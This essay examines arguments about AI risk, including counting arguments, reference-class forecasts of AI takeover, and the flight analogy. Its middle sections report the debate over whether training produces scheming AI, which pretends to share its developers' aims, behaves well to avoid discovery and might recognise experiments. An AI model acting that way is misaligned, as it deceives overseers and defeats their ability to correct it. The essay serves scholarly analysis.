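*Counting arguments in AI safety* has a similar example in its discussion. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, since most might produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet many intelligent animals have legs, because legs helped their ancestors. Selection can make a property common even if it is rare among the possibilities, but the example doesn't show whether training selects for kindness.

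Gyges cites two passages as evidence that Yudkowsky relies on counting. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" (a numerical description of what an agent wants) would do nothing we find worthwhile. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. The first passage describes only what would follow if the utility function were chosen at random. The second covers every possible method of training, and by Yudkowsky's own 2008 advice, a claim that broad needs a reason that applies to all of them.

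Gyges also accuses Yudkowsky and some of his readers of claiming only that a dangerous AI could exist when critics challenge them, and making a much stronger claim at other times. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same criticism of the effective altruism movement, some of whose members work on risks from AI. It argues that they switch between claiming that an unfriendly AI is possible and claiming that it is likely, and call both claims the "orthogonality thesis".

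### What defenders say the argument is for

Defenders reply that the size of the space was meant only to show what is possible. Arbital's entry on orthogonality leaves open what researchers will want to build. Another entry, *Mind design space is wide*, allows that most designs may share some property, and suggests that designers who don't want that property look for an unusual design that lacks it. On this reading, the argument is a reply to people who think that any intelligent machine must turn out kind, or that any must turn out hostile.

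The defenders' case for danger is about training, and goes roughly like this:

1. Developers adjust a network until its outputs score well. They don't write its goals into it directly.
2. Many different goals would lead to the same good scores.
3. Goals that lead to the same behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in new situations.
4. A system that understood it was in training could behave well for that reason alone, whatever it wanted.

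Proponents of this argument often support it with an analogy to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. People nevertheless use contraception, and one commenter notes that fertility in South Korea has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's version is closer to an extended metaphor than to a testable theory. The analogy does rest on a causal connection, since selecting for results doesn't determine the goal that produces them. But developers can retrain a system when they notice an unwanted result, and evolution can't look ahead in this way.

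A video game experiment also provides direct evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still went right and ignored it. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned identical scores in training, as in the second step of the argument. But placing the coin at random in only a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. A huge number of other rules would also have fitted those levels, and the system learned none of them.

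### Counting what training could produce

The second step is a kind of counting argument, though over a much smaller space than all possible minds. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a version of it in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). That version, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report, concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to the argument, a system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since it would behave well to avoid discovery. There are therefore "more" schemers that score well, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

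Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. A network that has memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones, while one that has learned the general rule must get them right. Far more possible networks memorise than learn the rule, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce networks that fail on new examples.

A network learned to add two four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. There are 19,999 possible sums. Of all the ways to assign sums to pairs that agree with the 992 training examples, fewer than one in 10^180,000,000 get even half of the other pairs right. An argument from the size of this space would imply that larger networks do worse on new examples, because they can represent more wrong rules, but they usually do better.

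Networks can represent the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The settings of these networks were often close to those of good networks. In one demonstration, ordinary training avoided all the bad solutions nearby and reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

Belrose and Pope objected that arguments of this kind rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give equal probability to each outcome when we have no reason to favour any. They concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

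### Counting programs instead of results

Evan Hubinger, who has argued that scheming is a real risk, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of functions. A function is a complete list of which output goes with which input. There is only one function for a given straight line, but a huge number of programs draw it, because a programmer can add comments or other useless material to a short program.

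Suppose a network's memory were a one-megabyte file, which is 8 million bits. A table of memorised answers might take up half of it, leaving 4 million bits free, so about 2^4,000,000 different files contain the table. A general rule might need only 8,000 bits, leaving 7,992,000 free, so about 2^7,992,000 files contain the rule, which is 2^3,992,000 times as many. If we count this way, we correctly predict that networks learn general rules, and Belrose and Pope's parallel argument no longer works.

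The argument for scheming could still fail. Counting programs amounts to favouring simple ones, so the argument depends on whether a schemer is simpler than an honest system. Steven Byrnes, another participant in the discussion, thinks it may be, because "Pursue whatever goal happens to be here" is a short instruction, and a capable enough schemer would give the right answers in training with almost any goal. But he grants that deception requires extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. He also limits his argument to AI already capable of long-term planning and deception.

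Belrose and Pope doubted that results about idealised programs apply to neural networks at all. Hubinger agreed that he had no airtight proof and that many of his assumptions could be wrong. Counting programs therefore fixes the method but does not give a reliable estimate of how likely scheming is.

### Where the two sides differ

Few people on either side argue that every possible mind is equally likely to be built. One commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* who thinks counting provides evidence put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10^9,999. After allowing for training on human text and further training after that, the commenter raised this to roughly 50%. The numbers were only illustrations, but the final estimate depends almost entirely on the effect of training.

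An initial chance that small is less of an obstacle than it looks, because picking out one case in 10^9,999 takes about 33,000 bits of information, or just over four kilobytes. Developers train models on vastly more text than that. The difficulty is whether the information selects for the goals people want, or only for behaviour that looks the same during training.

This is where the two sides disagree. Belrose and Pope hold that goals are a way of describing patterns of behaviour. If a system behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, they see no further fact about whether it has the right goals. Their opponents think a system could have a goal that training never revealed, so it might stop behaving well once it had the power to act on that goal. In the toy case, both sides would accept the formula and argue about *c*, the share of trainable minds with harmful goals. Experiments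 like the one with the coin can help in a way that adding more possible minds wouldn't, because they show which of several rules training favours and how much extra data changes the result. A deliberate schemer would be harder to study this way, since it might recognise the experiment.

### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Some AI sceptics have also relied on the properties of a much larger space than the one that matters. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that no practical method could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. To illustrate the difficulty, they note that a fifteen-minute conversation could involve about 10^270 situations, roughly the number of ways to make 900 binary choices.

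Gyges treats this number as the core of their case, but the proof itself doesn't depend on it. They imagine an engineer who can collect perfect examples of situations and human responses, and who can use any learning method. The engineer only has to find a program that gives human-like responses somewhat more often than chance, and only has to succeed some of the time. They then argue as follows:

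1. Take a different problem, in which every example is a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. Either some small program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which.
2. Earlier work showed that this problem is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow out of control as the strings get longer.
3. Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. Run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beats chance, the first case holds, and otherwise the second does.
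4. The fast method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the third step. The labelled strings can follow almost any pattern, including those that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, so a method that learns it need not work on these strings. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

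Guerzhoy adds that one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs" without changing the mathematics. The result would be a proof that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, though machines have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out complicated procedures, some of which can't be learned from their results. He notes that people have limited memory and usually write down intermediate steps, which would make the procedures easier to learn. He claims only that whether human-like AI is achievable remains an open question.

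Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems merely look human-like and fail under rigorous tests. But their theorem uses a much lower standard than human-likeness, requiring only somewhat better performance than chance. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, so a chatbot that answers in ordinary English easily meets that standard in everyday conversation. This doesn't strictly refute a theorem about how the required computation grows, but it is strong evidence that the theorem isn't about the kind of data people produce. The number 10^270 is not an obstacle in itself either, since the network that learned addition saw only about one in 100,000 of the possible problems.

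### Minsky's case for convergence

If builders and evolution both reach only a small part of the space, minds with separate origins might end up with some of the same ideas. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that intelligent aliens would share some of our ideas. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, so he expected aliens to have notions of objects, causes and goals, and to break hard problems into easier ones. He also proposed a "sparseness principle", according to which two similar things produced by relatively simple processes tend to be identical.

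Minsky's evidence came partly from an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They listed the simplest Turing machines, minimal computers that each follow a short set of rules, and ran the first few thousand. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer by one. Minsky regarded this as a fragment of counting. Machines that counted in a slightly different way would be far more complicated, so a mind that tried simple processes first would find ordinary counting long before it found those machines.

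Minsky gave a similar argument about numbers. Suppose somebody tries to invent an arithmetic without the number 4 and decides that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once the inventor has made everything consistent, only the names of the numbers have changed. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic itself or enormously complicated, so we and aliens could understand each other about numbers.

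Minsky, like Hubinger, gives simple processes more weight, so the vast number of complicated alternatives makes little difference. But what counts as simple depends partly on how one writes the rules, and a few thousand tiny machines are a narrow sample. Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and accepted that sparseness must fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. He also thought sparseness might not apply to beings who had developed far beyond us.

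Trained networks partly match in which things they represent as similar. This is consistent with Minsky's view, although learning from human data could also explain it. Even if he is right, the orthogonality thesis could still be true, because arithmetic, planning and a grasp of cause and effect are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would need them as much as one whose goal was to cure diseases.

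## Choosing a reference class for a mind unlike any before it

We can't tell how likely a future AI is to do some particular thing from the few minds we know or from the vast number we don't. Forecasters often estimate this kind of probability from a reference class, a group of past cases whose record they apply to the new one. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the record of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar. People who forecast the effects of advanced AI disagree about whether anything is similar to it.

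### One case in several classes

The logician John Venn described the problem of choosing a reference class in 1866. Every person or event has many properties and therefore belongs to many classes, and the records of those classes can conflict. Venn supposed, using made-up figures, that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both classes, so he can't tell from the figures whether to go.

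The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer assessing a 22-year-old driver in Leeds should use figures for Leeds drivers under 25 rather than all Leeds drivers, if its records for the younger group are reliable. Narrowing a class makes its members more like the new case but leaves fewer of them, and a class of people exactly like this driver would contain only that driver. The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with Venn's Englishman.

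Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo that a thousand people attended but only ten paid to enter. Ten of the thousand were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we class him with everyone at the rodeo, 10% if we class him with the Scouts, and 33% if we class him with the Canadians. Reichenbach's rule excludes the 99% but gives no way to choose between the other two.

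In this case the totals show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in all, so someone who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. If twelve people had paid, the totals would not have settled whether he did. Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues more generally that two conflicting classes can often support an informative conclusion, even without data on the cases they share.

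Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance. Many philosophers had regarded it as a defect only of frequentism, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a class. Another view defines a probability as someone's degree of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, nobody has to choose a class, but then it is unclear why anyone should act on the number. If beliefs must fit the evidence, we have to ask which evidence, which raises the same problem.

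As a partial remedy, Hájek treats every probability as conditional. The chance that Alfred didn't pay is 10% given that he is a Scout, and 33% given that he is Canadian. These statements don't contradict each other, but Hájek concedes that someone deciding whether to accuse Alfred would still need to know which figure to use.

### Many predictions and a single one

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission. Both are right on average for every group that anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individuals. The hospital can use the disagreements to improve the models:

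1. Collect the patients for whom model A gives a clearly higher probability than model B, and separately those for whom it gives a clearly lower one.
2. Take the larger group and count how many of its patients did return.
3. Compare the result with both models. If they predicted 40% and 20% on average, the true rate must be at least ten percentage points away from one of them.
4. Correct the model that was wrong, which makes it more accurate, and repeat.

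Each correction reduces a model's squared error by at least a certain amount, and that error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. By then the models agree closely about nearly all patients. In Roth and Tolbert's example, bringing two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of cases takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

The first superintelligent machine would be a single case with no record of others like it. Roth and Tolbert say that statistics alone can't solve the reference class problem for a single case. Forecasters make many checkable predictions about AI, such as next year's benchmark scores, and can use the results to improve their methods. But they would again have to judge which cases are similar to decide whether skill at predicting benchmark scores carries over to predicting the effects of a new kind of mind.

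### Four classes for advanced AI

Suppose we want to know whether advanced AI will take over most of the resources that people now control. We could class it as software, as a major technology, as a new species or as a change in the growth of the world economy. Laplace's rule of succession can turn each record into a probability, including a record with some successes. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success next time is

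(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The first three records in the table are invented for illustration. The last is based on a remark by the economist Robin Hanson that humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming. It appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection mostly of blog posts from 2008.

| AI classed as | Times the newcomer took over | Chance for AI |
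|---|---|---|
| A software product | 0 of 10,000 | 0.01% |
| A major technology | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| A new species in a habitat | 10 of 100 | 11% |
| A change in the growth of the world economy | 3 of 3 | 80% |

The answers range from one in ten thousand to four in five, and larger samples would not narrow that range, because the dispute is about which set of past cases applies. There is some reason for each choice. AI runs as software, companies sell it as a technology, it may pursue goals as animals do, and it could do much of the work the economy depends on. Other writers compare AI with flight, a class with one member, or with machines that do the work of an organ.

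The economic class includes farming and industry because they transformed the world, and it leaves out the many inventions that did not. Anyone who puts AI in this class has therefore already assumed part of the answer, that AI will be transformative. People who agree on the class can also interpret its record differently. Hanson uses the same transitions to argue that a single AI is very unlikely to take over the world.

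Actual estimates also vary widely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a 2022 forecasting tournament on the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, at least 100 times what the lowest quarter of the forecasters gave. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

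Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecast based on past cases is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced those cases and the one behind the new case. The two are almost identical for coin tosses. The choice of data might change an estimate for car accidents by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. A Greek exit from the euro was harder to classify, because it could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They think extinction by AI is much harder to compare with past cases than any of these, and conclude that past cases can offer insight but not a probability that could justify government policy.

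This objection counts against very low estimates as much as high ones. A government that does nothing because it has no reliable estimate is still making a choice about the risk.

### Hanson's forecast from past growth

In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished two ways to forecast a project's outcome. A forecaster taking the inside view considers the plan and the obstacles to it, while one taking the outside view considers how similar projects turned out. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes one of the experiments that favour the outside view. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

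In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson applied this approach to AI. He thought people who imagined in detail how AI might transform the world forgot how quickly errors build up along a chain of guesses. He looked instead at the few occasions when growth suddenly became much faster.

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, puts the doubling time of the hunter-gatherer population at about 250,000 years. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast again. If another transition speeds up growth by a similar factor, Hanson expects the economy to double in between a week and a month. His figures suggest slower growth, since dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. He also counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven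 in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so the next transition might already be overdue.

The same history made Hanson doubt that one AI in a basement could take over the world. Each transition seemed to give those who started it less of an advantage over everyone else than the one before. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson suggested that people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on one another, so it was harder for a small group to displace the rest. Later in 2008 he gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky would put it at over 10%.

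### Yudkowsky's objection about causes

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems "drawn from a barrel of causally similar problems", such as homework assignments. For a few other problems, such as calculating the path of a Moon rocket, engineers understand every part well enough to predict an outcome that nobody has seen before. He thought self-improving AI was neither kind of problem, because it would change the causes that had produced earlier trends. He recommended a "weak inside view" for it, which means reasoning about the causes but drawing only rough conclusions, and only when the reasons strongly support one conclusion over others.

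His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. He was willing to extend the trend from 2008 to 2015 because similar engineers would be designing the chips. But he saw no reason to expect the old rate to continue if minds that think a million times faster replaced those engineers. He would predict faster progress without saying how much faster.

The same objection applies to Hanson's growth rates, since people did both the farming and the industrial work. Yudkowsky asked why the transitions had happened and whether the same causes were still operating. This is close to Bartha's requirement that an analogy identify a connection that could also hold in the target case. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue roughly as before.

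Hanson replied that it was a mistake to divide features into deep and superficial ones, because every description leaves out most details and a useful one keeps those that matter for its purpose. We need to know a hammer's length and the weight of its head to judge how well it drives nails, but whether it conducts electricity to judge if it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm. He added that economists had tested their descriptions of innovation and growth on many different events, whereas Yudkowsky had developed his own ideas about "optimization" and few other analysts had used them.

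Yudkowsky answered that descriptions also carry assumptions. He wrote that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came very close to assuming the conclusion.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about a possible precedent for self-improving AI. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became dramatically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from many users, which a small group can't supply alone. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a mouse with a self-improving AI. He thought the important difference was how quickly and directly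 a system's output improved the system itself.

AI has not developed as either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected in 2008. Hanson thought engineers would probably copy a human brain first, and Yudkowsky thought they were more likely to write the program directly, but the most capable systems are now large language models. Several companies have models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to Yudkowsky's scenario of one project leaving the others behind. But people still direct much of the research, so the change in causes that Yudkowsky had in mind has not fully happened.

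### Reference class tennis

By 2010 a third person, a commenter known as taw, had proposed another reference class. It grouped the expected transformation by AI with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and taw said that none of them had come true. Yudkowsky replied that he could choose a class too, consisting of the origin of life and the start of human design. Its lesson would be that people who expect things to go on much as before end up far too conservative.

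He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it fits their chosen class. If one AI rapidly improves itself and pulls ahead, they can compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they can compare that to the invention of farming, and if nothing much happens, to a failed prophecy.

Under Yudkowsky's test, a reference class is proper if the new case differs from its members no more than they differ from one another. A student's last three assignments are a proper class for the next one, which resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other. In his view, farming and industry alone are not a proper class for self-improving AI, because both depended on human minds.

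The test is a good warning, but someone still has to judge which differences matter. A loose class also passes more easily than a tight one. If we add the first animal brains to farming and industry, the members differ so much that AI may be no further from them than they are from each other, but a class that loose supports only a vague forecast. And even when a class fails the test, reasoning about causes may not do better.

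Hanson objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and never tried to end the discussion by appealing to the outside view. He proposed that each side say what its concepts leave out, and that both check how well others had done using those concepts. This is a fair demand, because a causal argument can sound convincing and still be wrong. Yudkowsky had admitted in 2008 that he could hardly think of a historical case in which a simple trend and a causal argument had clashed, so there was almost no record by which to judge his method.

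But economists earned their track record studying economies in which people did the thinking. The dispute is over whether that record applies to an economy run by machines, so the record can't settle it. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without labels such as "singularity" and asking how much we can learn about AI from them. He thought we would learn very little from the invention of farming if it were described this way.

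### How "outside view" changed its meaning

By 2021 people discussing AI were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, listed things he had heard people call by that name, including extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He included one model of when advanced AI would arrive on both this list and his list of inside views.

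Kokotajlo was concerned that people trusted the weaker methods because of the stronger one's reputation. The Christmas shopping experiment supports forecasting from the record of very similar cases, but it gives no reason to dismiss an idea for sounding strange. He recommended replacing the phrase "outside view" with the name of the actual method. For example, he would call a comparison an analogy if it rests on a small sample or weak similarities, which arguably describes Hanson's forecast from two or three transitions.

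One reader replied that speakers usually make their method clear, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would help enough. Yudkowsky expected the change to achieve little, because people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting".

### Humans as a sample of all observers

The choice of class can produce a forecast about AI without any evidence about AI. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that we should each reason as if we were a random sample from a class of observers. This often works well. If 95% of people have one version of a gene and you don't know which version you have, you should think yours is probably the common one.

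Pereira uses the widest possible class, all conscious observers in all of space and time, and gives more weight to those with more conscious experience. Without this weighting it would already be surprising to be human, because other animals greatly outnumber us. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If anyone creates a superintelligent AI, many more will follow.
2. Most of the conscious experience that ever exists would then belong to AIs.
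3. A randomly chosen piece of experience would therefore be very unlikely to be human.
4. Ours is human, so superintelligent AIs probably never become dominant, and it is less likely that anyone will create one.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 billion humans ever live, and that superintelligent AI, if it comes, adds 10 trillion minds of equal weight. Without the AIs, a random observer is certain to be human. With them, the chance is

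100 billion / (100 billion + 10 trillion) = 1/101.

Being human therefore shifts the odds by about 100 to 1 against the AIs ever existing. Someone who started with a 50% probability that they will exist would end with about 1%, and someone who started with 90% would end with about 8%. If we leave AIs out of the reference class, a random observer is human whether or not the AIs will exist, so nobody's probability changes.

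Whether to include the AIs in the reference class depends on whether they would be conscious, and Babic and Wilson argue that we can't establish this even for present systems. The philosopher John Searle argued that a digital computer only manipulates symbols and so understands nothing. Pereira replies that a single neuron understands nothing either, yet a brain does.

A more basic objection is that nobody could have been someone else, just as a sheep could not have been a cow. Pereira answers that reasoning as if identities were drawn at random gives good results, even though he doesn't think they were. He cites an example from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others receive them in a later one. If all the recipients bet that they live in the later century, 5,000 win and three lose. But everyone in that example knows that the 5,000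 people will exist, whereas we are trying to find out whether the 10 trillion AI minds ever will.

Some philosophers also hold that one's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. In the example, this would favour a future with the AIs by 101 to 1, which exactly cancels Pereira's shift.

Pereira claims only that the argument lowers the probability of superintelligent AI, and accepts that human-level AI could still be more likely than not. The argument also covers intelligent species throughout the universe, so even if few of them create superintelligent AI, humans might be one of the few that do.

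### Using several classes

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson used several reference classes to estimate when developers would build AGI. He gave the most weight to the class of very ambitious goals in science and engineering. He included AGI in it because experts agree that AGI will eventually be possible and several well-funded laboratories are trying to build it. Because researchers have often reached such goals within decades, he favoured a probability of at least 5% for success in the first 50 years of effort. From this he derived a probability of at least 1% for AGI by 2036 and at least 7% by 2100.

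A more flexible version of Laplace's rule roughly reproduces these figures. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within the next *k* years is

*k* / (*b* + *n* + *k*),

where *b* is larger for goals that seemed harder at the start. The original rule sets *b* to 1. A 5% chance in the first 50 years means that 50/(*b* + 50) = 0.05, so *b* is 950. Counting from 1956, when AI research became a field, 65 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The other rows are for comparison and are not Davidson's.

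| Chance of success in the first 50 years | *b* | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,950 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 950 | 1.6% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 200 | 5.7% | 23% |
| 50% | 50 | 12% | 41% |

Davidson also used definitions of a trial other than a calendar year. According to Epoch AI, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%. By design, the method uses little information about how AI systems work, so its result is a starting point, which anyone using it in late 2026 should revise in light of what AI has done since.

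Past cases can also help identify what is new. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt points out that none of the many technologies people have developed has caused a catastrophe on the scale he was considering. We therefore can't assign a probability far above the historical rate just because AI is a technology. Someone who expects a catastrophe has to name a relevant feature that earlier technologies lacked, such as the ability to pursue goals, and someone who doesn't expect one should explain why that feature won't matter.

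A forecaster can then take a weighted average of the classes' estimates. With equal weights, the four classes in the earlier table give a 23% chance that AI takes over most of the resources people now control. If the weight of the economic class is cut from 25% to 5% and the other three share the rest equally, the chance drops to 8%. Most of the average comes from the class with the highest figure, so the forecaster should also report the separate estimates and the reasons for the weights.

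Estimates that run from 0.01% to 80% can still be useful. An easy precaution may be worth taking even if the risk is only 1%, but a burdensome one that makes sense only above 50% needs better evidence than any of these reference classes can provide.

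## Flight as a precedent for building minds

Some arguments about artificial minds start from an existence proof, a working example that shows something is possible. Birds are heavier than air and fly, so the laws of physics allow heavier-than-air flight. Human brains have general intelligence, so the laws of physics allow that too. A working example also puts an upper limit on what the function requires. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts, so the laws of physics don't require more than that for general intelligence.

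An existence proof doesn't show when people will manage to build something or how much it will cost. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, yet engineers have worked on fusion power since the 1950s without completing a commercial power station. The US War Department gave Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a piloted flying machine, which crashed twice in late 1903. The Wright brothers spent roughly $1,000 on theirs and flew it that December.

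An existence proof also doesn't supply a method, and it can suggest a bad one. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a history of NASA's work on aerodynamics, attributes part of the delay in achieving flight to the belief that people had to imitate birds. The inventor Hiram Maxim argued against imitation in the 1890s. In *Natural and Artificial Flight*, he recommended the propeller because machines don't share animals' difficulty with rotating parts. He thought a machine with flapping wings would be as hard to build as a locomotive that walked on legs.

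An existing example also doesn't prove that better performance is possible. Just as a bird is no evidence that an aeroplane can break the sound barrier, a human brain is no evidence that a mind far more capable than any person's is possible, so anyone who expects such a mind needs a further argument.

Even so, an existence proof removes one large obstacle. Faster-than-light travel has no such proof. Nobody has observed anything that outruns light in a vacuum, and relativity gives a reason to think that nothing can. In 1994 the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble of distorted space that could in theory carry a ship faster than light, but the bubble would require negative energy in amounts that nobody knows how to produce. People who propose such a ship must first show that physics allows it, while people who propose a machine with human-level intelligence only have to justify the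 step from brains to machines.

### Newcomb's case against flying machines

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in the United States, rejected the corresponding step from birds to aeroplanes. Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), based his main argument on how weight and wing area grow:

1. Build two flying machines that are exactly alike, except that one is twice as large in every dimension.
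2. The larger machine has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and so 8 times the weight.
3. It has only 2² = 4 times the wing area.
4. Each square foot of its wings must therefore hold up twice as much weight.
5. As machines get larger, they will become too heavy to fly before they can carry a person.

Animals seemed to confirm this. Most fliers are small insects, and the largest flier Newcomb mentioned, the condor, reportedly had difficulty flying after a heavy meal. He predicted that the first successful flying machine would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

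Newcomb returned to the subject in October 1903, in an article that he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He added that a bird is a complete machine with its own brain, whereas an aeroplane has to carry a pilot, who adds about 150 pounds of dead weight. He also argued that no engine could push and pull as flexibly as muscle, and that the machine would fall if it stopped in the air. He compared flight to squaring the circle, a problem that occupied mathematicians for centuries until they proved it insoluble.

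Simon Newcomb considered it as well established as any physical fact that no combination of known materials, machines and forces would let people fly long distances. He allowed that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity, might make flight possible. The Wrights flew eight weeks after his article appeared, and by the time he reprinted it, they had made a 24-mile flight.

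### Where Newcomb's argument failed

The first four steps are correct, and the mistake is in the fifth. A wing's lift depends on its speed as well as its area. In level flight the lift equals the weight *W*, so

*W* = ½ *ρ* *v*² *S* *C*,

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* is the speed, *S* is the wing area and *C* depends on the wing's shape and tilt. If the weight rises eightfold and the area fourfold, *v*² has to double. The larger machine must therefore fly about 1.4 times as fast, but it can still fly.

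Newcomb knew that speed adds lift. He wrote that a wing ten feet square, or 100 square feet, would need to move no faster than a few hundred feet per second to carry a man. But he couldn't see how anyone would land at that speed. The Wrights' machine had about 510 square feet of wing and flew at only about 45 feet per second. Maxim had already described how to land, by touching the ground while moving forward and sliding to a stop. A machine can also glide if its engine fails. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 flights without an engine before he died in 1896.

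The law also applies only to machines of the same design. The inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a larger machine could combine many small ones. Newcomb accepted this but asked how anyone would harness the small machines' combined power. The Wrights stacked two light wings and braced them with wires, so they didn't need to scale up a smaller design.

Newcomb thought a larger engine would give less power for its weight, but Maxim had found that engines of 200 to 400 horsepower could be lighter for their power than very small ones. Langley's unpiloted steam models, which weighed about 25 pounds, had flown more than half a mile in 1896, five years before Newcomb made his prediction about watchmakers.

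The condor is among the heaviest living birds, but living birds are a narrow sample of the fliers that evolution has produced. They gave Newcomb no example of a flier as heavy as a man, yet *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile that palaeontologists first described in the 1970s, probably weighed around 200 kg.

### Engine power as a key variable

Newcomb's law does imply that larger machines of the same design need more powerful engines, because they have to fly faster. Let *K* be the ratio of an aeroplane's lift to its drag, reduced to allow for losses in the propeller. If the engine makes up a fraction *f* of the total mass, each kilogram of engine must supply

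*g* *v* / (*f* *K*)

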